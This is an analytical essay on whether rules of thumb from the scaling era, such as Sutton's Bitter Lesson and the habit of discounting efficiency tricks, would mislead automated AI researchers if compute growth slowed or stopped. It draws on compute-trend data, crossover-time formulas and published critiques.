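# Scaling-era heuristics that could mislead automated AI researchers under a compute plateau

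## What the rules are and what they assume about computing power

Machine-learning researchers cannot test every idea at full size, so they use rules of thumb to choose which ones to pursue. Many of those rules took hold while the compute available to leading AI developers grew severalfold a year. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, testing or running AI models, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Some rules may have worked partly because compute was growing fast. Those rules could mislead researchers during a compute plateau, a period in which the compute available to a developer, or to the whole field, stops growing or nearly does. Such a plateau is hypothetical, and compute is still growing fast.

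Suppose an automated researcher, meaning an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets machine-learning experiments with little human direction, has to choose between two ways of training a language model. One adds a fiddly trick to the standard recipe and halves the cost of training today. The other is simpler and does worse than the standard recipe at today's scale, but should overtake the trick at about a hundred times the compute. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years if the developer's compute quadruples every year, and five years if it grows 2.5 times a year. While compute stays flat, the simpler method stays behind, and choosing it wastes compute.

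The case is invented, but AI researchers already give AI systems a fast-growing amount of work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reported in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. The agents cannot yet fully replace staff. In a November test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organization's own work, and none met its standard for employees. Neither finding measures how often AI systems choose the research method themselves.

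### Training runs, loss and compute-equivalent gain

In a training run, a program feeds text through a model piece by piece and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next piece better. Researchers track the loss, which measures how far off the predictions are, so lower is better. Before the run, they choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero). Epoch AI estimated that the largest run it then knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

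Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern, which predicts a model's loss from its compute, size or data. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are constants estimated from past runs. With α = 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. Researchers can fit the curve on small, cheap runs and extend it to large ones, at the usual risk of extrapolation.

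Loss is an awkward measure for comparing methods because the same reduction takes little compute at a small scale and a great deal at a large one. The compute-equivalent gain, f(C), avoids this problem. It is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to match what an older method achieves with compute C. If the older method reaches some loss with 10^24 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, then f(10^24) = 2.

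That factor can vary with scale. A scale-neutral gain stays constant as C grows, a scale-growing gain rises and a scale-shrinking gain falls. A scale-specific gain appears only near one model size, for example when a setting suits only models of that size. The invented choice above is between a scale-neutral trick and a scale-growing method. In the table, the simpler method's gain starts at 0.5, meaning that it initially needs twice as much compute as the older method, and rises in proportion to C^0.3.

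| Compute the older method would need (today's target = 1) | Gain from the trick | Gain from the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.0 |

The two gains are equal at about 100. Because the trick's gain is constant, a developer using it reaches that point when its own budget has grown about a hundredfold. The crossover time is how long compute must keep growing before the scalable method overtakes the one that is better today. If compute must grow by a factor R and grows by a factor g each year, the crossover time is log R / log g. For R = 100, that is 6.6 years if compute doubles each year and about 25 years if it grows 20% a year, by which time the comparison is probably no longer meaningful.

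The answer is just as sensitive to the estimate of how the gain scales. If the exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the methods meet at about 1,000 times the compute. Reaching that takes five years if compute grows fourfold a year, which is the same delay that a slowdown in compute growth from 4 to 2.5 times a year would cause. So an automated researcher could get this choice wrong even with a good forecast of compute.

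### The rules and the premise behind each

Four pieces of advice lean on growth in ways that are easy to state:

- Prefer simple, general methods that improve with compute, the lesson of Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The premise is that the extra compute will arrive soon enough for the advantage to show.
- Discount clever tricks that add complexity for a fixed gain. The premise is that growth will soon dwarf the gain: when compute quadruples yearly, a trick that halves training cost is worth six months of waiting.
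- Trust settings tuned on small models. This is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning on a small model and applying the settings, by a fixed rule, to a large one. The premise is that the target keeps moving to sizes at which nobody can afford to tune directly.
- Spend compute on the next, larger training run instead of squeezing more out of the present model. The premise is that the next budget will be several times bigger and will make the present model obsolete.

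Few of these rules rest only on the assumption that compute will grow, so a rule may still be good advice if that assumption fails. For example, simple methods are also easier to debug, and small experiments need little compute however compute changes over the coming years.

### Four kinds of plateau

Flat compute for the whole field is the most sweeping case. Developers could then expand only by taking chips from one another, and the growth that all four rules assume would end for most developers. Flat spending would not bring this about for some time, because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, it can still enlarge the stock of chips for years. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the industry then installed the same amount every year and retired nothing, the stock would still grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the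 third. A particular company could also keep growing while the total stayed flat. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so their combined compute could grow five- to sevenfold before they held all of it.

If computing power keeps growing but more slowly, the advice changes only by degree. Crossover times lengthen, so a scalable method is worth backing only if its advantage is expected closer to the current scale, and a trick with a fixed gain saves more months of waiting than before. The rule about small models mostly still holds, since models keep getting bigger and the biggest remain too expensive to tune directly. There is less reason to move on to the next run when it takes longer to become affordable.

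A limit on compute can also affect one country or company while others keep growing. US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some chips appear to evade the controls. According to Epoch AI, trade records are consistent with about $3 billion of chips having reached China through Malaysia. China's stock of compute can be small and still be growing, so these figures don't establish a plateau. But a developer whose own compute stopped growing would have reason to doubt the preference for scale and the discount on tricks, even if both still worked for rivals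 abroad. It could still copy methods that developers with more compute had proved at large scale, but their published scaling laws and settings would be less useful where they described models too large for it to train.

The remaining kind of plateau is in experiment compute, which is used to try ideas rather than to train the final model or serve users. If experiment compute stays flat while the number of AI workers multiplies, there will be more ideas to test with the same compute, so each idea will get a smaller trial. More then depends on whether small trials predict large runs, so this plateau most affects the trust in small-model settings and the rules for allocating compute. The preference for scalable methods may be unaffected, because final training runs can keep growing.

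Some figures point toward such a squeeze, including the monthly doubling in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. If the number of research agents and the compute for experiments had grown at those two rates, each agent would have ended the year with 57% as much experiment compute as it had at the start. This is an illustration, since nobody has published how many agents do research or how much experiment compute they get. A report listed on Epoch AI's page *The finances of AI* estimates that, on supply alone, the memory in chips shipped through 2027 could run at most 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

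Researchers disagree about whether scarce experiment compute would hold so many workers back. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, is about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, and so themselves, faster and faster without new hardware. Davidson regards the compute bottleneck as the best objection to that scenario.

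### How fast compute is growing

Computing power is still growing, at a rate that depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip production data. The record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to its data on individual sites.

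A change in the growth of computing power shows up first in new capacity. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data show signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. If the computing power added each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

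Compute has grown faster at the leading companies than in the field as a whole. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You writes that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold; Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023.

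That lead cannot last indefinitely. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world total.

A developer's total compute can also grow faster than its training runs. The commentator Alex Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, relays a report that most Claude models released this year trained on less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. If that is right, Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing buyers of compute, is putting much of its added compute into something other than larger final training runs. To tell which rule applies, a researcher has to know which of these two budgets is growing.

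### What could slow it down, and what is holding it up

Construction is the most visible difficulty. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press coverage from October, lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, limits on grid connections, and permit delays. After state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the company issued a force majeure notice to protect itself in case the project is delayed or canceled. Goldman Sachs, according to the digest, expects that only half of planned data-center capacity may materialize in the near term.

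Local opposition adds to this. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) note that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and cite an estimate that half of proposed US additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. In this opinion piece, they welcome the slowdown and argue that, with new capacity scarce, developers should spend less on training and more on serving customers. If a company took this advice, its training compute would plateau while its total compute kept rising.

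Chips are also scarce, but this shortage is attracting investment. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes tight supplies of memory and of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and a resulting rise in investment further up the supply chain. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second.

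The evidence conflicts on whether financing will limit AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which profits from the sale, promised to cover much of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stopped paying, and that support made most of the borrowing cheaper. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest supported portion. The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from three cloud-computing companies, names capital as the primary bottleneck. Those companies have to raise a great deal of capital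 themselves.

Epoch AI's study dates from August, and conditions have worsened since. MacCarthy and Klaus put the loss in the November market fall at about $3 trillion and cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The largest builders also have less cash to spare than before. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Anthropic case shows that lenders were willing in early 2026, but they may not be as willing in 2027.

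One estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the word fragments that language models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Unmet demand gives the industry a reason to keep building, but also a reason to move chips from research to serving.

The amount of spending required may limit compute growth more than any single obstacle. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the existing supply, fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole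 economy. Slower growth within a few years therefore looks considerably more likely than flat compute, and a plateau for the whole field would probably take some further shock.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

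The model has two equations. In the first, time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A:

Y = F(A · C)

The second describes how research raises A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is experiment compute, λ reflects how much additional experiments help, and β reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E, so better algorithms are partly a product of compute growth. Time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly steady rates over the period, and Whitfill and colleagues derive from this that the two growth rates are proportional. If the growth rate of compute halves, say from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate of time horizons halves too.

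Whitfill and colleagues checked one implication on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies. On logarithmic scales, a straight line with one shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each model family and benchmark its own starting level. The figure rose to 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had split compute between model size and data. Two families are limited evidence, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, and the points bend slightly at the top.

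The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which have compute growing at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slowing. Under these projections, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The most distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the bend in the data is real, the delays are longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The forecast is untested because the assumed slowdown is more than a year away.

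The weak point is the assumption that research labor, human or AI, never limits progress. This excludes the feedback loop that Davidson discusses, and it looks less plausible now that researchers' use of AI agents is growing so fast. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder slowdown, with compute limits somewhat slowing the growth of time horizons and greater investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

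Whitfill and colleagues forecast slower growth, but their second equation can also describe a full plateau. If experiment compute E is flat, A^β rises linearly over time, so algorithms keep improving but at a shrinking percentage rate. They estimate recent algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of roughly 2 to 37. If progress starts at 3.5-fold a year and β is 1, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, four years of flat experiment compute would raise A about sixfold, compared with 150-fold at the old pace. If training compute were flat too, all of that sixfold progress would come from better methods.

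The model represents all algorithmic gains with a single number, A, that multiplies compute equally at every scale, so it assumes that they are all scale-neutral. If many of them are scale-growing, part of the progress now credited to algorithms depends on growing compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. If researchers have passed over useful tricks because growth made them seem not worth the trouble, a plateau would leave more room for progress than the equation implies.

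## The preference for simple methods that scale

The best-known argument for passing over such tricks is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of the problem.

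### Sutton's argument and its premise

Sutton says the ultimate reason for the lesson is that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. He writes that most researchers have worked as if the computation available to their programs were constant, in which case using human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance". But massively more computation becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it then overtake those that cannot.

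Sutton's main argument would fail if computation were constant, a condition he names in a parenthesis. He treats constant computation as a mistaken assumption, which it was in 2019.

He accepts that researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but he thinks the two conflict in practice. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation.

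Sutton draws his evidence from the history of AI. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern 20 years later, but also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that in each field, built-in knowledge helped at first but later stopped helping and even got in the way, and that the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

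These cases are better evidence that simple methods that scale win eventually than that they win soon. Computers mastered Go two decades after chess, and Sutton himself says that statistical methods took over language processing gradually, over decades. Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, objects in his notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson is no guide to what to do in the next five to ten years.

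Nielsen also points out how much human knowledge went into Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov. It evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second using about 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess. One feature adjusted the value of a rook whose path was blocked by a pawn in a position to capture, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a program that taught itself chess the way DeepMind's AlphaZero later did would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, combining search with expert knowledge was the best method for the compute of the day and remained the best for years.

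About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked its premise in *A Better Lesson*. He wrote that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects reported the doubling time of a single chip's computing power was going from one year to twenty. As a guide to AI, this was at best premature, because companies bought far more chips and designed better ones, and training compute kept growing severalfold a year. Well-informed people already expected the premise to fail in 2019, which is a reason for caution about the same prediction now.

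### How long the scalable method takes to overtake

A small model turns Sutton's comparison, between the length of a research project and the arrival of more computation, into numbers. Let f(C) be the compute-equivalent gain of a trick over the scalable method, and suppose that it is f₀ at today's compute C₀ and shrinks as compute grows:

f(C) = f₀ · (C/C₀)^(−k)

The constant k sets how fast the advantage shrinks. The methods tie when f(C) = 1, which happens once compute has grown by a factor R = f₀^(1/k). With this R, the crossover time, log R / log g, becomes

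t = ln f₀ / (k · ln g)

With illustrative values of f₀ = 2 and k = 0.3, compute has to grow about tenfold before the scalable method catches up.

| Annual growth in compute (g) | Crossover time | Trick's gain after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 years | 1.32 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 1.77 |
| 1.1 | 24 years | 1.94 |
| 1 (no growth) | never | 2.00 |

The last column matters because tricks take time to develop. If this one takes a year, then at fourfold growth it arrives with a gain of only 1.32 and has eight months of use before it falls behind. At 1.5-fold growth it arrives with a gain of 1.77 and stays ahead for almost five years. The trick is the same in both cases, but fast growth makes it a poor use of effort by shortening its useful life.

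Sutton's premise is about the price of computation, but recent growth in compute has come mostly from larger budgets. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, the raw compute of a frontier training system has been rising about 3.55-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys has been rising only 1.39-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth. If the formula uses only that part of the growth (g = 1.39), the crossover in the example takes seven years.

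A developer that stopped raising its budget but kept buying the newest chips would be in roughly that position. Over a three-year project its compute would grow 2.7-fold, compared with 45-fold at the recent frontier rate. Computation would still be getting cheaper, so Sutton's premise would hold, but the increase would be hard to call massive. Researchers who learned Sutton's lesson during the spending boom may believe too strong a version of it.

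The crossover time also depends on the exponent. With k = 0.1, the crossover takes five years even at fourfold growth. If k is zero or negative, it never happens, so the prospect of more compute is no reason to avoid the trick.

The formula leaves out switching costs. Without them, a developer would use the trick until the crossover and the scalable method afterward, with no reason to accept the weaker method earlier. Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, quoted in Martin (2025), recommends something close to this: "Add structures needed for the given level of compute and data available", then remove them later, because they will hold back further improvement. Because Chung's rule depends on the level of compute, a researcher who followed it on a plateau would keep the structures.

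Sutton's stronger preference makes sense only if the structure is hard to remove, or if the people who build it are slow to abandon it. Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* gives the example of his own work at Oxford, where he spent months designing specialized neural-network architectures. In early 2021, they were beaten outright by a simple system that used far more compute in pretraining, the initial and usually largest stage of training. Albanie spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock, and came to favor simple methods that scale.

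The story is good evidence for Sutton's account of attachment and wasted time. It also shows that a method can become obsolete even if the researcher's own compute doesn't grow, because a competitor's can. If compute plateaus in only one country or company, even the best trick may produce a worse model than a rival's.

### What survives a plateau

If compute stopped growing for everyone, there would be no reason to choose methods that do worse today but scale better, but the preference for simple, general methods wouldn't reverse in every case.

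Many simple methods that scale already outperform hand-designed ones with today's compute, and a plateau wouldn't change that. Neural networks, for example, recognize objects better than hand-designed edge detectors do. A researcher who reacted to flat compute by going back to hand-written rules for vision or speech would lose decades of progress.

Sutton also makes a second argument, without mentioning the cost of computation. The contents of minds, he writes, are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents, because these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. Researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. If people can't write down everything that matters about a street scene or a conversation, they still won't be able to under a compute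 plateau.

This argument shows that hand-built knowledge is limited, but not that learning alone does better when compute is fixed, because a model trained with fixed compute also captures only part of the world's complexity. Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which in his account ends when more computation becomes available. On a plateau, knowledge that saves the model learning can stay useful for much longer.

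How much computation building in knowledge saves depends on the domain. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle physics, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks Sutton's bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Brooks gives the example of convolutional networks, which assume that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He argues that learning this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Sutton lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems keep, so the disagreement is partly about how much to build in.

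The second argument does not apply to many tricks in today's research. A better rule for updating a model's parameters, or a more efficient way of computing the same layer, makes good use of computation without building in a theory of objects or minds. Researchers who cite *The Bitter Lesson* against such a trick are relying only on the argument from growth, which would not hold under a compute plateau.

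Simple methods also have fewer parts that could be at fault when a training run fails, and they are easier to combine with other improvements. A method with five components has 10 pairs of components that might interfere with each other, and one with ten has 45. Checking these pairs takes experiment compute, which a plateau makes scarcer relative to the number of ideas.

Simple models also run efficiently. In *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations*, a talk from the trading firm Jane Street, a speaker says that machine-learning models are extremely simple, so engineers expect very high performance from the code. A complicated trick can lose part of its advantage by running less efficiently. If it halves the arithmetic but the hardware performs that arithmetic at only 60% of the usual speed, the speedup is 1.2x instead of 2x.

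A more recent example from chess shows that a program can win without using the most compute. Leela started with only the rules and became the best program in the world by playing against itself on an enormous scale. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) recounts how the developers of Stockfish, a conventional program, then trained a network hundreds of times smaller, put it inside their efficient search, and beat Leela decisively with a program that can run on a phone. Stockfish's victory is an argument against choosing the biggest model, but it hardly supports relying on human chess knowledge, because search and learning are the two methods that Sutton recommends. It suggests that researchers with limited compute can gain a lot by combining general methods carefully.

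Automated researchers might weaken another of Sutton's objections to hand-built knowledge, that it is a colossal waste of researchers' time. If AI agents do the work, that time becomes abundant, though the compute for testing each trick is still scarce.

### Whether research would adapt to fixed compute

The discussion so far takes the available methods as given, but a long plateau could also change which methods researchers look for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe two possibilities in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper examines when AI systems that improve AI research could keep accelerating progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute.

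Economists who model AI progress conventionally set capability equal to A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Like the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this treats all algorithmic gains as scale-neutral. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that progress has in fact favored large scales. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues offer a deliberately extreme alternative:

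capability = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. If T stays at 10 while A rises from 1 to 10, in arbitrary units, capability rises from 10 to 100. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100, whereas the conventional formula would put it at 10,000. With fixed compute, capability cannot exceed T². Even if automated researchers greatly improved algorithms, most of the improvement would have no effect until compute increased. Doubling T to 20 would then immediately raise capability fourfold.

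On this model, working on ever more scalable algorithms during a plateau is mostly wasted effort. But the model includes only one kind of algorithm, so it cannot show whether some other kind of research would be worthwhile.

The other possibility is that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because the researchers themselves were scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers short of compute would have no incentive to look for algorithms that need a lot of it, and could not test any they found. If compute stayed limited, researchers or AI systems might instead find algorithms that make better and better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives lead innovation to favor particular inputs.

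Past data cannot easily separate the two explanations, since both imply that gains during a period of fast growth would be largest at large scale. Their predictions for a plateau differ. The nearest real cases come from developers who already work with limited compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* discusses one such case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, in considering whether capabilities can advance with frozen compute. These cases are suggestive at best, because a developer with few chips can copy ideas that better-supplied rivals have tested, and a field-wide plateau would leave no such rivals.

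A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that compute shortages push researchers into hand-engineered tweaks that don't work or have no lasting value. The commenter says that researchers skip the trial and error that leads to real discoveries, and that they test good ideas on too small a scale to convince anyone. The commenter then supposes that computers had stopped improving around 2011, when a new high-end graphics processor had three gigabytes of memory, and asks whether all the later progress in deep learning would still have happened and would merely have taken twice as long.

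The thought experiment is persuasive about 2011 but less so about a plateau that began now. The compute that xAI is estimated to have used for Grok 4 is enough for 50,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. In the same discussion, another commenter replies that improving software takes many relatively small runs, not one big one. Small runs help only if they predict results at the scale that matters.

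A METR study reported by Cunningham and colleagues also gives some direct evidence on whether AI agents can find improvements for small training runs. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns diminished much faster than the returns to human work and roughly leveled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors' labor cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent results come from a single run on a single task, and METR published them in July, so newer models may get further. Still, the study is evidence against the hope that agents under a compute plateau could keep finding small-scale tricks.

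The extreme formula is unlikely to be literally true, because some known improvements help at small scales too. But an incentive to find good methods for fixed compute doesn't guarantee that many exist. A plateau would probably redirect some progress toward such methods, but nobody has measured how much.

### Objections that apply while compute is still growing

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, made an earlier version of the argument that circumstances select the methods. In her 2020 paper *The Hardware Lottery*, she argued that ideas in AI often succeed or fail because of how well they fit the existing hardware, regardless of their merit (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI startup*). In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker took up what she called a decades-old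 debate over whether bigger is always better.

Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* goes further and disputes that extra compute still brings reliable improvement. If she is right, the case for preferring scalable methods has already weakened, even without a compute plateau. In the crossover formula, a scalable method that gains less from each increase in compute has a smaller k, so it takes longer to overtake the alternative.

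Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep beating larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on her essay, adds that she found the same pattern across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. She credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as finetuning models to follow instructions and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that their record on the tasks people care about is "murky or inconsistent".

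The comparisons are less damaging to scaling than they look because they count parameters rather than compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model used about a fifth of the larger one's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold reduction in compute is still impressive, but part of the small models' apparent advantage comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. Distillation also requires a large model that has already been trained.

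The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly agrees with Hooker about scaling laws. Developers and investors rely on the relationship between scale and performance because it has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But it is an observed regularity that could break down at larger scales, and it predicts technical measures, not value to users. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

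Hooker told Kahn that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, because the architecture was becoming saturated. The report that most of this year's Claude models were trained on less than 10^26 FLOP would fit that forecast. But Anthropic's spending on compute is still quadrupling each year, so the company evidently expects some benefit from it. Hooker also has a commercial interest in the question, because her startup, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million to build AI systems that use less computing power.

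Her examples are fairly encouraging for research under a compute plateau. Within a few years, developers got much better results from small models, using methods that would still be available if compute stopped growing. This is consistent with the idea that research could adapt to a limit, although these developers worked in a field that was still scaling.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Anna Rogers questions whether large language models, the usual proof of Sutton's lesson, support it. She distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The soft reading is that approaches relying on researchers' knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Rogers doubts that many language researchers believe the hard reading. She objects to the soft reading because it covers only the knowledge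 that researchers put into the program and leaves out the knowledge in the training data.

Rogers argues that Sutton's analogy with chess and Go does not hold for text. A game-playing program can generate unlimited data of uniform quality by playing, but text has to be written by people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Synthetic text does not remove this dependence because, as she explains in slides on the essay, a model can generate more examples of what a summary looks like but cannot supply the facts in it. She also notes that developers now select training data to do well on particular benchmarks, which she compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. Brooks made a similar complaint in 2019, calling it sleight of hand to move human work from the program into the training set.

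Sutton himself expressed doubts on a September 2025 podcast, which Rogers quotes. He said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he wondered whether systems that learn from experience would supersede them.

Sutton's defenders can reasonably reply that people wrote most of that text for their own purposes, and a general method learned from it without anyone encoding the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry. That is still a win for general methods over researchers' insight. Rogers's objection is also weaker where a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, because a model can then learn from its own attempts, much as it would in a game. She is skeptical of this too, and cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than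 pretraining did.

If Rogers is even partly right, researchers facing a plateau could do better than hand-written rules by putting human knowledge into the data, whose quality can keep improving while compute stays flat. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, but they expect some kinds of data progress to last longer than others. Better filtering of pretraining text looks like a one-time boost. The data and practice tasks used in later stages of training may be easier to keep expanding, and AI systems could help make them.

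## The discount on clever tricks

A researcher whose compute has stopped growing would want to know which of the many published tricks for more efficient training are worth using. Experienced researchers tend to distrust them all. The usual advice is that most published improvements vanish at scale, so it is safer to ignore a new one until someone has shown that it works on a large model.

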